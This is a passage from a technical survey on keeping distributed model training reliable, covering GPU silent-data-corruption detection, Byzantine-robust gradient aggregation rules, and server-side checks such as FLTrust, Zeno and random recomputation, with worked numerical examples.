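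Both studies trained each model entirely on one machine. If one of 64 workers in an averaged run had a 5.1% error in its gradient, the average would shift by 0.08% of that gradient's length. The shift would be larger relative to the average itself, because sampling noise makes individual gradients longer than their mean, but it would still be under 1%. This suggests that most faults do little harm in large runs, though it is inferred from single-machine tests. Lei and colleagues report that an incident in a real job on about 10,000 GPUs caused clear spikes in the loss and gradient norm. Errors of a few percent on one GPU could not have caused those spikes, so some real faults must be far larger than those Ma and colleagues measured.

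### Detecting harmful updates

Real faults are rare and hard to control, so other researchers inject errors. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits in matrix multiplications while training models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters on a single GPU. Faults in the backward pass did much more damage than faults in the forward pass, because they corrupt the gradient directly.

Their detector computes the typical size of the update for each group of parameters and records the largest of these values. If this number changes much more between two steps than it did early in training, the software repeats the step before continuing. A jump in the gradient norm makes the test more sensitive, and a norm of infinity or NaN always triggers a repeat.

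| Parameters | Final loss, no faults | With faults | With faults and repeated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

The detector slowed training by about 1%. The faults came once every 100 steps on average, far more often than in practice, and each one undid the progress of about 30 to 40 steps. The researchers also switched the fault off while repeating a step, but on a real faulty chip the repeat could go wrong too.

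In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) injected errors into each part of a layer in two small models, with 135 million and 124 million parameters, to find which computations most need protection. Some of the most lasting damage came from errors in the queries and keys, which determine how strongly each word draws on earlier words. These errors barely changed the loss at first, so monitoring the loss would miss them. Errors in most other parts of the forward pass caused larger spikes in the loss that faded. The location of the error mattered much less in the backward pass.

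TrainSDC therefore protects the parts differently:

- It computes the queries and keys twice and compares short fingerprints of the results.
- For the rest of the forward pass, it checks whether the size of the values changes by about the same factor on every worker.
- Before the backward pass, it multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵, and it divides the gradient by the same number afterwards.

The multiplication works by changing the exponent bits that BF16 stores. The entry of 2⁻²⁰ from the earlier example becomes 2⁻⁵, which changes that example's exponent bit from 0 to 1. Flipping the bit now makes the number 65,536 times smaller instead of larger, and losing one entry of a gradient does little harm. The multiplication can't protect the highest exponent bit, because that bit is 0 for every number below 2.

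Xia and colleagues tested the method on six GPUs with two larger models, where it added 1.65% to the training time of Llama 3.2-1B and 6.76% to that of Qwen3-0.6B. Under heavy fault injection, unprotected training diverged, while protected training ended with a loss within 0.001 of a fault-free run's. In the same tests, the detector by Altenbernd and colleagues added 11% to 12% to training time and removed only part of the damage. Altenbernd and colleagues had reported an increase of 1%. The difference may come from the length of a step, since a check that runs once per update takes up a larger share of a short step. Both methods still need testing on real faulty chips and in large runs.

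### What an operator can do

An operator can start with stress tests, preferably ones that resemble the real job. Google Cloud's *Proactive prevention* describes screening GPUs for silent errors while they train real language models. Meta (2025) runs artificial workloads outside production to make intermittent faults easier to reproduce. But Zheng and colleagues found that standard stress tests missed more than 60% of their defective GPUs, because many faults appear only with particular operations and ranges of numbers. Lei and colleagues tested the vendor's diagnostics on eight faulty machines that had passed earlier screening. The diagnostics took hours and found two of them.

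The operator therefore also needs checks during training. Monitoring the loss and gradient norm costs almost nothing, but it catches few faults and often catches them late. Zheng and colleagues compared it with two other methods:

| Method | Real defective GPUs found | Injected faults found | Average delay, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the loss or gradient norm | 25% | 16–17% | 109–127 |
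| Checking the optimizer's records against fixed bounds | 50% | 33% | 25 |
| Repeating the computation and comparing | 100% | 91% | 3 |

The 100% needs some caution, because a GPU that no method had ever exposed could not be on the list.

AEGIS reduces the overhead of such comparisons enough to run them all the time. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results after the forward pass and recomputes them during the backward pass. If the order of operations is fixed, the two results should be identical, so AEGIS only has to compare their fingerprints. This check exposed 12 of the 18 incidents.

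AEGIS also uses checksums for matrix multiplication. Suppose a GPU multiplies the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the one with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The result has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. Multiplying the first matrix by the row sums of the second, 11 and 15, must give the same two numbers. If the GPU computes 58 instead of 50, the second row adds up to 101 instead of 93, which reveals the error. For large matrices, this check takes far less computation than repeating the multiplication. Rounding can hide a fault, so AEGIS adds up the results in 32 bits before the GPU rounds them to 16. It then repeats suspicious computations while the GPU would otherwise be idle. When AEGIS checked only a sample of the multiplications, the whole system slowed training by 0.86%.

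Some chips now have built-in checks. Google's Ironwood processor, for example, can check its arithmetic while a job is running, according to ServeTheHome's *Google Ironwood TPU Swings for Reasoning Model Leadership at Hot Chips 2025*.

Repeating a computation on the same chip can miss a fault that occurs every time, so it is better to compare the result with one from a second machine. Ma and colleagues suggest adding a spare worker that repeats the computation of a different worker at each step. In a run with 64 workers, this takes 1.6% more hardware and checks each worker once every 64 steps. If a fault affects one in 100 of a worker's steps, the spare worker needs about 6,400 steps on average to catch it, or roughly eleven hours at six seconds per step.

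After an alarm, the operator has to find out whether hardware caused the problem. A common test, which the reference page *Silent data corruption* describes, is to rerun from a checkpoint and see whether the problem happens again. A software error, such as dividing by the wrong token count, should recur every time. But one or two repeats may not be enough to tell. Zheng and colleagues describe a ByteDance job in which a defective GPU caused loss spikes. ByteDance ran the job ten times from the same checkpoint. The loss spiked in the first two runs but not in the next two, and later spikes came at different steps.

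ByteDance now uses a system called SDCHunter for this:

1. It divides the workers into two halves and gives both the same batches from the latest checkpoint.
2. It compares fingerprints of the values that pass between parts of the model.
3. If the halves disagree, it repeats the work on a third set of machines to see which half is wrong.
4. The operator removes the suspect group and resumes training on the remaining machines.
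5. Engineers search that group for the defective GPU while training continues.

The job is usually running again within an hour. The method requires a fixed order of operations during normal training too, which changed the time per step by less than 0.01%. It has found 40 defective GPUs so far.

The operator should roll back to a checkpoint from before the fault began. This may not be the latest checkpoint, because a fault can go unnoticed: one of the machines that Ma and colleagues tested corrupted its gradients continually without visibly changing the loss. The rollback must also restore the optimizer's state, because the current state retains traces of the wrong gradients.

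### Why chosen errors are harder to catch

Two faulty chips rarely make the same mistake, so comparing their results with a third machine's usually shows which ones are wrong. SDCHunter depends on this, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that it would fail if every set of machines produced the same wrong result. Independent faults are unlikely to cause this, but an attacker who controls several workers can easily arrange it.

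Random errors that seriously damage a model tend to be very large, so they can be detected from the size of the gradient or update. Small random errors partly cancel over many steps, unlike an attacker's small constant shifts.

Checking a faulty chip can make the fault less likely to appear. Two of the GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied made fewer errors under detailed monitoring, probably because monitoring changed the timing of operations. Repeating the real workload often enough will usually expose such a fault, but a dishonest worker can avoid detection by computing correctly whenever it expects a check.

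## Replacing the average with a rule that resists outliers

A server that can't recompute gradients to check them can still replace the average with a robust aggregation rule. Such a rule limits the effect of a minority of wrong vectors, even if the server never identifies them.

The earlier example of ten workers can illustrate such rules. Nine honest workers send 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, which have a mean of 1.0. The tenth sends −19, which lowers the average of all ten to −1.

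### How the rules work

The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately. The server sorts the workers' values for that parameter and takes the middle one, or the mean of the middle two if the number of workers is even. Here the fifth and sixth values are both 1.0, so the median is 1.0, and it would stay 1.0 whatever the tenth worker sent.

The trimmed mean discards the b largest and b smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest, where b is the number of Byzantine workers the server is set to tolerate. With b = 1, it discards the −19 and the 1.2 from an honest worker, and the other eight values average 0.975.

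The geometric median is the vector with the smallest total distance to all the workers' vectors. (The average has the smallest total squared distance, and the squaring is what lets one remote vector dominate.) For a single parameter, the geometric median equals the ordinary median, but for longer vectors the two can differ a lot. If three workers send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0) and the model doesn't move at all. The geometric median is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the same as the average. No formula gives it directly, so the server approximates it:

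1. Start from a guess, such as the average.
2. Weight each worker's vector by one divided by its distance from the guess.
3. Take the weighted average as the new guess, and repeat until it hardly changes.

In the example, the guess starts at −1. The false value is 18 away and the honest values are about 2 away, so the false value gets about a ninth of an honest worker's weight. The first pass moves the guess to 0.75, and later passes bring it closer to 1.0.

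Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues introduced, selects one worker's vector and discards the rest. For each vector, the server finds the n − b − 2 nearest other vectors and adds up the squared distances to them. It then selects the vector with the lowest total. With ten workers and b = 1, each total covers seven neighbours. A worker that sent 1.0 has a total of 0.08, one that sent 0.9 or 1.1 has 0.12, and the one that sent −19 has about 2,788, so Krum returns 1.0.

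If the totals covered all the vectors instead of only near neighbours, two Byzantine workers could together defeat the rule, as Blanchard and colleagues show. Suppose eight honest workers send 1.0, one Byzantine worker sends −99, and a second sends −10.1, which is about the mean of all ten values. The value closest to the mean always has the smallest total squared distance to the others, so the server would choose the second Byzantine worker's vector.

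Clipping shortens every vector longer than a limit C before the server averages them, which bounds the shift at 2bC/n, as an earlier section showed. With C = 1.5, the −19 becomes −1.5 and the average is 0.75. Centred clipping measures distance from a reference v instead of from zero, and v is usually the result of the previous step:

v(new) = v + (1/n) · Σ (vᵢ − v) · min(1, C/‖vᵢ − v‖)

If v is 1.0 and the limit is 0.5, all nine honest values stay as they are, the false one counts as 0.5, and the result is 0.95. Repeating the calculation from there brings it to 0.944, where it stays. In *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) prove that a bias of this kind can remain even if the server starts from the true honest mean, and that it grows with the share of Byzantine workers and with the differences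 between honest ones. Their own rule gives no weight to vectors beyond the limit. In the example, this returns 1.0, but it would also ignore an honest worker whose data put it outside the limit.

Nearest-neighbour mixing can be applied before any of these rules. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) replace each vector with the average of its n − b nearest vectors, counting itself, and then apply the chosen rule to the results. With b = 1, the nine values nearest to any honest value are the nine honest values, so each honest value becomes exactly 1.0. The false value becomes the average of −19 and the eight values nearest to it, which is −1.24. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum then all return 1.0.

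| Rule | Result in the example | Arithmetic grows with | Byzantine workers tolerated out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | −1 | nd | 0 |
| Average after clipping at 1.5 | 0.75 | nd | no fixed limit |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.0 | nd | 4 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.975 | nd log n | 4, with b set to 4 |
| Geometric median | 1.0 | nd per pass | 4 |
| Krum | 1.0 | n²d | 3 |
| Mixing, then median | 1.0 | n²d | 4 |

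Here n is the number of workers and d is the number of parameters. No rule that uses only the vectors can tolerate half or more of them being wrong, and Krum needs n to be greater than 2b + 2. The last column shows when a rule breaks down completely, but the following sections show that a rule can do badly long before that.

### What the rules cost when nobody attacks

Krum and mixing both compare every pair of vectors, but this adds little to the computation needed to train a large model if the machines share the work. With 64 workers, there are 2,016 pairs, and comparing them takes about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per update for a model with 70 billion parameters. Training that model on a batch of 16.8 million tokens takes about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations, at the usual estimate of six per parameter and token, so the comparisons add less than 0.01%.

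A ring all-reduce passes on only sums, so the machines need the exchange described earlier, in which each one collects all the workers' versions of one chunk. Each machine then applies the rule to its chunk and sends the result to the others, with the same total traffic as the ring. The median and trimmed mean work chunk by chunk unchanged. For Krum, the machines compute squared distances on their own chunks and sum them across machines, which adds only one number per pair of workers to the exchange.

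Krum's larger drawback is a noisier update, because it uses only one worker's vector and so gets none of the noise reduction that averaging provides. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019), in *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension*, calculate that Krum may need up to n times as many steps as averaging. Their remedy, multi-Krum, averages the vectors with the lowest totals. Counted in steps, it is about (n − b)/n as fast as averaging, or 94% as fast with 64 workers and b = 4.

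Krum and multi-Krum score a vector by its overall distance from the others, which lets an attacker concentrate the whole error in one parameter. Honest vectors typically lie σ√d from their mean, so a false vector can match the others in every parameter but one and differ there by as much as σ√d. With a billion parameters, that is more than 30,000 times the normal noise. Another variant, multi-Bulyan, prevents this by combining the selected vectors parameter by parameter, using only the values close to the median. It needs at least 4b + 3 workers, so ten workers can tolerate only one attacker, and it is about (n − 2b)/n as fast as averaging. These speeds come from proofs about the number of steps and exclude the time spent exchanging and comparing vectors.

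The median wastes less data than Krum. If the noise is normally distributed and there are many workers, the median's variance is about 1.57 times that of the average. But when the noise is lopsided, the median is also biased. In the first section's example, the four possible gradients (−2, −4, +2 and −12) have a mean of −4 but a median of −3. Training with the median would settle at x = 1.8 instead of the best value, 1.64, even though every worker is honest and draws from the same data. Larger minibatches make the noise more symmetric and reduce this bias.

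### Measuring a rule's error

To compare rules in general, researchers ask how far the result can be from the honest mean, relative to how much the honest vectors differ. A rule F is (b, κ)-robust if

‖F − v̄‖² ≤ κ · (1/h) · Σ over honest workers ‖vᵢ − v̄‖²

where h = n − b is the number of honest workers and v̄ is the mean of their vectors. The right-hand side is κ times the honest vectors' variance. The inequality must hold for any vectors and for any choice of n − b workers as the honest ones, because the server doesn't know which they are. In the ten-worker example, the honest variance is 0.0133, so a rule with κ = 0.125 can miss the honest mean by at most 0.041.

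Clipping at a fixed length does not satisfy this definition for any κ, because its error depends on the limit C and not on how closely the honest workers agree. If all nine honest workers sent 1.0, their variance would be zero and a rule that satisfied the definition would have to return 1.0, but clipping at 1.5 could still give 0.75.

A short argument gives the smallest possible κ. Suppose n − b workers send 0 and b workers send 1.

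- The workers that sent 0 may be all the honest ones. They agree perfectly, so the rule must return 0.
- The b workers that sent 1 may be honest, with b liars among those that sent 0. The honest mean is then b/(n − b) and the honest variance is b(n − 2b)/(n − b)².

The server receives the same vectors in both cases, so it returns 0 in both. In the second case its squared error is b²/(n − b)², and dividing by the variance gives

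κ ≥ b/(n − 2b)

| Byzantine workers out of 10 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible κ | 0.125 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 2 |

The limit rises steeply as the share of attackers approaches half. Preparing for more attackers also raises it, even if they don't exist, because κ depends on the number the server prepares for.

Allouah and colleagues compared several rules with this limit. When attackers are few, the trimmed mean's κ is of the order of b/n, which is the best possible. For Krum, the median and the geometric median, κ stays at around 1 or more even when b is tiny compared with n. This is because these rules leave out much of what honest workers send, even when there are no attackers, as in the example of the biased median above.

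Mixing repairs this. Allouah and colleagues prove that if b of n workers are Byzantine, mixing gives a rule with coefficient κ a new coefficient of at most 8b(κ + 1)/(n − b). For κ = 4, this bound is 0.4 with one Byzantine worker among 100, but 4.4 with one among ten, which is no improvement. Wang and colleagues point out that mixing provably helps only if the share of Byzantine workers is below κ/(8 + 9κ), which is always less than a ninth. The tests described below gave better results than this bound suggests.

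### How momentum exposes a wrong vector

In an earlier example, honest values of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 and false ones of −4 and −2 had a median of −0.1, which has the wrong sign. The trimmed mean with b = 2 also returns −0.1. Because both false values are at the bottom of the list, the middle value is the lowest honest one, which here is negative. Xie and colleagues prove that when nearly half of the workers are Byzantine, this can happen once every component of the gradient is smaller in magnitude than σ/√(n − b − 1), which occurs as training converges.

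Krum can select a false vector when Byzantine workers send identical vectors. With 25 workers, 11 of them Byzantine, Krum adds up each vector's distances to its 12 nearest neighbours and selects the vector with the lowest total. If the 11 Byzantine workers all send the same vector, ten of the distances in its total are zero and only two are to honest vectors. An honest vector's total has 12 nonzero distances, so the false vector can have the lowest total if it isn't too far from the honest group.

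Both failures depend on honest vectors being far apart compared with the length of their mean. Worker momentum reduces the part of this spread that comes from sampling. Each worker keeps a running average of its own gradients, like Adam's m with β in place of β₁, and sends that to the server. If the noise is independent from step to step, the running average has √((1 − β)/(1 + β)) times the noise of a single gradient. For β = 0.9, the noise shrinks by a factor of 4.4, which would otherwise take 19 times as much data per step. The three honest workers would then send about 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, and the median with the two false values would be 0.05, which has the right sign. Small-shift attacks also become easier to spot, because a shift that used to fit inside the honest spread now falls outside it.

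The workers must apply momentum before the server combines their vectors. If the server takes the median of noisy vectors first and smooths the results afterwards, it only smooths a sequence that may already point the wrong way. With a plain average the order makes no difference, because averaging and momentum are both linear operations.

Momentum also has drawbacks. With β = 0.9, much of what a worker sends comes from gradients computed up to about ten steps earlier, when the model was different, so the learning rate must be small enough that the model hasn't changed much since. Workers must also take part regularly, because a phone that trains only once has no past gradients to average.

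Ruan and colleagues tested the effect with 17 workers on the MNIST digits, with no attackers. When the workers' data were similar and each gradient came from a single example, Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median all trained much worse than plain averaging, and momentum closed most of the gap. When the workers held very different digits and used 64 examples per gradient, momentum barely narrowed the gap.

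### The limit when honest workers differ

Momentum can't help in the second case because the differences between workers aren't noise. Suppose nine workers send −1, one sends +1, and at most one of the ten is dishonest. If the worker that sent +1 is dishonest, the honest mean is −1. If that worker is an honest hospital with unusual patients and one of the other nine is dishonest, the honest mean is (−8 + 1)/9, or about −0.78. These two means are 2/9 apart, and the server receives the same ten numbers either way, so whatever it returns is off by at least 1/9 in one of the cases. More steps or larger minibatches won't remove this error.

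A (b, κ)-robust rule must return −1 here because the other nine hospitals agree exactly, so the unusual hospital has no influence. If everyone is honest, the right answer is −0.8. A patient group that only one participant treats can therefore be left out of the model even without an attack.

How much this harms training depends on the form of the differences. Ruan and colleagues describe it with two numbers, G and B, chosen so that at every point in training

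(1/h) · Σ over honest workers ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖² ≤ G² + B²‖ḡ‖²

where gᵢ is the exact gradient of worker i's loss and ḡ is the mean of those gradients. G covers disagreement that remains even at the joint optimum, where ḡ is zero. B covers disagreement that grows with the gradient.

Two clients with the losses ½x² and ½(x − 1)² have different minima. Their gradients, x and x − 1, are always 0.5 from their mean, so G = 0.5 and B = 0. Two clients with the losses ½x² and 2x² share a minimum, but the second loss is steeper. Their gradients, x and 4x, are each 1.5|x| from their mean of 2.5x, so G = 0 and B = 0.6.

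Ruan and colleagues prove that with a (b, κ)-robust rule and worker momentum, the squared length of the honest gradient falls to a floor of the order of

κG²/(1 − κB²)

Without momentum, the floor has a second term, in which the sampling variance σ² replaces G². They also prove a matching lower bound. For any κ and B with κB² below 1, there is a training problem and a rule with that κ for which the error is of this order, with or without momentum. The bound applies to the worst rule with a given κ, so a particular rule may do better on particular data.

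Under this formula, the floor rises quickly with the number of attackers. With ten workers, B = 0.6 and the smallest possible κ, it is about 0.13G² for one attacker and 7.1G² for four, more than 50 times as high. If G is zero, the floor is zero, because all honest workers then agree on where the optimum is. The floor for the loss is the floor above divided by a number that is small when the loss surface is flat, which fits the earlier example of a constant shift.

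B also limits how many attackers any method can tolerate. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) restates an earlier theorem that no distributed algorithm can guarantee anything once the Byzantine share exceeds 1/(2 + B²). This limit is one half when B = 0, a quarter when B² = 2, and a tenth when B² = 8. The "4 out of 10" in the table of rules therefore holds only when B is small.

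Operators cannot read G and B directly from their data. In *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) identified the sources of both when clients fit a regression. G has one part that grows with the distance between the clients' true parameters and another due to limited data. B² comes from sampling error and is inversely proportional to the number of fresh examples each client uses per round, so larger minibatches can bring κB² below 1. But their analysis assumes that all clients' inputs have the same spread in every direction, which rules out lasting differences in steepness like those between ½x² and 2x². When hospitals take different kinds of measurements, such differences also contribute to B, and more data could not remove that part.

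These limits apply when the server has no information except the vectors. A server that also has its own trusted data can do better, as the next section describes.

### When the plain average does better

The theory so far covers attackers who can send anything. In many federations, a more likely problem is a participant that follows the procedure but has wrong labels in its data. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the plain average can be the better choice in this case.

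A false label has a limited effect on the gradient. In softmax regression, a simple classifier, the gradient on one example is never longer than twice the length of its input, whatever the label. A worker with false labels can therefore be only a limited distance A from the honest mean. If δ is the share of such workers, the average moves by at most δA, and the floor for the squared gradient is of the order of δ²A². For a robust rule, the floor depends instead on ξ, the largest distance of an honest worker from the honest mean. When each worker holds examples of only one class, A and ξ are about equally large, and Peng and colleagues obtain these floors:

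| Rule | Order of the floor | With 10% poisoned | With 40% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | δ²ξ² | 0.01ξ² | 0.16ξ² |
| Trimmed mean | δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)² | 0.016ξ² | 4ξ² |
| Centred clipping | δξ² | 0.1ξ² | 0.4ξ² |

The figures leave out constant factors, so they are better for showing how each rule's error grows than for comparing the rules at a given share of poisoned workers. The average's error also matches the lower bound that Peng and colleagues prove for all methods that don't know which workers are poisoned.

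In a simplified example of how trimming can fail, ten workers each hold a different class, and each sends 1 for its own class's parameter and 0 for the others. For every parameter, the trimmed mean with b = 1 discards the single 1 as an outlier, along with one of the zeros, and returns 0, so the model learns nothing. The average returns 0.1 for every parameter, and if one worker's labels are wrong, only about a tenth of the result is wrong.

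In their experiments, one of ten workers changed all its labels, for instance turning each digit b into 9 − b. When each worker held a single class, the average was the most accurate of the rules they tried, on both digits and photographs, though every rule was less accurate than training without an attack. The trimmed mean failed altogether on neural networks in this setting. When the data were evenly mixed, the average was clearly less accurate than the robust rules for softmax regression. For neural networks on mixed data, most rules came close to the accuracy of training without an attack.

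One class per worker is an extreme case, and real hospitals' data overlap far more. In Tertulino and colleagues' test on hospital records, the five fake hospitals also only inverted labels, but the median did better than the weighted average. An operator could roughly check which case applies by inverting one cooperating hospital's labels in a trial run. If this shifts the hospital's gradient by no more than the hospitals' gradients already differ from one another, the results of Peng and colleagues favour the average.

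None of this protects against a participant that makes up its vector. Limiting each vector's length gives partial protection and keeps most of the average's advantages, as long as the limit is loose enough to leave honest participants' vectors unchanged.

### Choosing a rule

Allouah and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 17 workers, four of them Byzantine, and distributed the digits very unevenly among them. They tried five attacks on each rule, including the small-shift attack and label changes. All workers used momentum. Training without attackers reached 98% accuracy. The table gives the accuracy under whichever attack lowered it most.

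| Rule | Alone | After mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 70% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19% | 75% |
| Trimmed mean | 27% | 79% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 75% |

Guessing gives about 10% accuracy. Mixing greatly improved every rule, although nearly a quarter of the workers were Byzantine and the proof guarantees an improvement only when fewer than a ninth are. Under one attack, however, mixing lowered the geometric median's accuracy from 92% to 81%. The accuracies are the best that each run reached at any step, so they leave out any later decline.

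An alternative to mixing, called bucketing, averages the vectors in small random groups before applying the rule. It did worse in these tests, with worst cases between 36% and 43%. Bucketing can also reduce the number of attackers a rule tolerates. With 20 workers in pairs, five Byzantine workers can spoil five of the ten groups, and no rule can tolerate half of its inputs being spoiled.

Wang and colleagues ran a newer comparison on the same digits, with 20 clients, six attacks and a less extreme split of the data, half evenly mixed and half sorted by digit. The results reported here are again the worst over all the attacks.

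| Rule | 5 Byzantine | 6 Byzantine | 7 Byzantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 88% | 87% | 58% |
| Trimmed mean | 88% | 75% | 32% |
| Geometric median | 22% | 10% | 10% |
| Krum | 13% | 50% | 65% |
| Centred clipping | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Cut-off by Wang and colleagues | 95% | 93% | 92% |

The ranking is almost the reverse of the earlier one. The geometric median was the best unmixed rule in the first test and one of the worst here, while the median's accuracy rose from 19% to 88%. Krum's apparent improvement with more attackers is mostly chance, because its accuracy varied by 40 to 50 percentage points between runs.

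Bit-flipping caused most of the low scores. With five Byzantine clients, the geometric median stayed above 92% under every other attack. Wang and colleagues also made one of the other attacks stronger than usual, so that its vectors were longer than the honest ones, which gives an advantage to a rule that drops distant vectors. Against the small-shift attack, centred clipping did slightly better than the cut-off at all three numbers of attackers. With seven attackers, for example, it scored 94% and the cut-off scored 92%. Rules also commonly do best in their designers' own tests.

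With six attackers and 70% of the data sorted by digit, accuracy fell to around 10% with the median and trimmed mean but stayed at 92% with the cut-off. So the milder division of the data explains much of the difference between the two tables. Both tests used a small model and an easy task, so they are useful for finding weaknesses but a poor guide to the accuracy of a large language model.

For a cluster with one operator, the average remains the sensible default, because every worker draws from the same shuffled data and the operator can repeat any computation. A robust rule would add noise or bias to every update to stop a rare event, and it would not help against planted examples. With little overhead, each worker can cap its own gradient's length before the all-reduce and withhold the gradient if it contains undefined numbers. This requires no exchange of separate vectors and would limit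 the damage from many faults, though not from a fault in the summing itself.

Limiting each update's length before averaging is the best-supported method for phones, mainly because of tests by Shejwalkar and colleagues. Rules that compare vectors are poorly suited to phones because data differ widely between phones and worker momentum is unavailable.

A group of hospitals or companies should first make sure each member has only one vote. If they trust one another's software and mainly worry about bad labels, the average with a length limit is a reasonable choice. If a member might send a made-up vector, the evidence favours applying worker momentum, then mixing, then the trimmed mean, which had the best worst case of the four rules in the first test. The same combination suits volunteers who all draw from one public dataset, because the limit caused by differences among honest participants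 hardly applies there.

Most of these rules also need a value for b, and guessing too low is worse than guessing too high. If two of the ten workers send −19 and the server trims only one value from each end, the other −19 remains and the trimmed average is about −1.5. Setting b to 4 when there is one attacker still moves the model in the right direction but, as the values of κ show, allows a much larger error. Wang and colleagues found that their cut-off still worked when they always assumed nearly half of the clients were Byzantine.

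Before relying on a rule, an operator should run it without attackers on data divided as in the real job, and check accuracy for each participant as well as overall. This shows whose data the rule is throwing away. The next runs should include one attack with very long vectors, one with small shifts and one with false labels, since each of the rules above did well against some of these and badly against others. The operator should record the accuracy at the end of training under the attack that lowers it most.

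## Checking contributions before they are averaged

A robust rule uses only the vectors it receives, so it can't distinguish an unusual hospital from a dishonest one. A server that has some trusted data, or can repeat a worker's computation, can check each contribution separately. Some of these checks work even when most of the workers are dishonest. The extra computation ranges from about one gradient per round to many times as much as the training itself.

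### Comparing with a trusted gradient

In a method called FLTrust, the server keeps a small set of examples that it has verified and computes its own update on them in every round. It then uses this update as a reference:

1. It computes the cosine of the angle between each worker's vector and the reference. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.
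2. It replaces negative cosines with zero and uses the results as the workers' weights.
3. It rescales every vector to the length of the reference.
4. It takes the weighted average.

Suppose the reference is (1, 0) and two honest workers send (3, 4) and (3, −4). Both have a cosine of 0.6 with the reference, and the result is (0.6, 0). A worker that sends (−1,000, 0) or (0, 1,000) gets a weight of zero, however many such workers there are.

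An attacker who roughly knows the right direction can do more damage. If a third worker sends (4, 3), its cosine is 0.8, so it gets more weight than either honest worker, and the result becomes (0.68, 0.24), although the second number should be zero.

Sampling noise increases this advantage. In an earlier example, honest gradients had length 10 and their mean had length 1, so an honest worker's cosine with the true mean is 0.1. An attacker who estimates the mean from a large batch can send a vector whose cosine with it is 0.7, get seven times an honest worker's weight, and use the component perpendicular to the mean to push the model in a direction it chooses. Larger minibatches at the workers would reduce this advantage, but more trusted data at the server would not.

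The trusted examples must also resemble everyone's data. If they all come from one hospital, hospitals with different patients lose influence, just as they do under a robust rule. The reference is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because the trusted examples don't contain the trigger.

### Measuring whether the loss falls

The server can also apply each worker's vector to a copy of the model and measure the loss on trusted examples before and after. A rule called Zeno scores each vector by how much it lowers the loss, minus a small penalty for its length, and averages only the highest-scoring ones. It can work even when most workers are dishonest if it discards at least as many vectors as there are false ones.

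In the first section's example, the model starts at x = 1 with a mean loss of 2.25, and the learning rate is 0.1. Without the length penalty, a gradient's score is the amount by which it lowers the loss. The correct gradient of −4 lowers the loss to 1.15 and scores 1.10. A reversed gradient of +4 raises the loss to 4.35 and scores −2.10. A gradient of −20 points the right way but overshoots, so it raises the loss to 6.75 and scores −4.50. The test therefore catches both wrong directions and excessive lengths.

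The check doesn't reliably catch small shifts. A gradient of −3.5 scores 1.02, only slightly below the correct one, and with few trusted examples, noise can easily hide that difference. If the server tested only on the example with input 2 and output 1, even the correct gradient would score −1.12, because a lower x fits that example better. The server should therefore compare workers on the same examples and look at their scores over many rounds.

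Measuring the loss requires only forward passes, which take about a third of the computation of training on the same tokens. If the server tests each worker's update on 1% as many tokens as the worker trained on, and measures the starting loss once for all workers, the tests add about 0.3% to the total computation. An update containing a backdoor also passes this test if it improves the model on ordinary text.

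### Recomputing a random sample

If the server can read a worker's examples, it can check the worker's contribution by recomputing it. To save work, it can choose a few contributions at random after the workers have sent them, recompute those from the same model and data, and expel any worker whose result was wrong. If it checks 5% of contributions, a worker that cheats once escapes detection with probability 0.95, and one that cheats 50 times escapes with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. The table gives the chance of escaping at other checking rates.

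| Share checked | 1 false contribution | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 5% | 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 80% | 11% | 0.001% | practically 0 |

Random checks work well against an attacker who needs many rounds, such as one who sends small shifts, but poorly against one who needs only a single round. The enlarged update described earlier, which planted a backdoor in one round, would escape a random check of 5% of updates 19 times out of 20. Limiting the length of each update helps because it forces the attacker to spread the same total change over many updates.

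The two measures together also limit the total damage. With ten workers and a length limit of 1.2, one false vector shifts the average by at most 0.24. At a 5% checking rate, the server catches a worker after 20 false vectors on average, which together shift the averages by at most 4.8. With a learning rate of 0.1 and plain gradient steps, those shifts move the model by less than 0.5. A robust rule without expulsion allows a small error at every step for the whole run.

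Expulsion has little effect if the attacker can return under a new name. An attacker can also spread 50 false contributions evenly across ten accounts. The chance that all 50 go unnoticed is still 8%, but each account has a 77% chance of avoiding expulsion.

To recompute a worker's gradient, the server needs the worker's examples and the exact model the worker started from. Ideally, it also performs the operations in the same order. Different kinds of GPU round differently, so the server may have to accept small discrepancies. If it accepts any vector within 1% of its own, an attacker can add a 1% error in the same direction at every step.

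Recomputation takes more computation when workers take many local steps before each exchange. Proof of learning reduces the work by repeating only part of the training. In *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) object instead that exact recomputation treats only one way of doing the work as correct. A volunteer who trains on more data than required sends a better update, but it would not match the server's result.

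### Giving several workers the same batch

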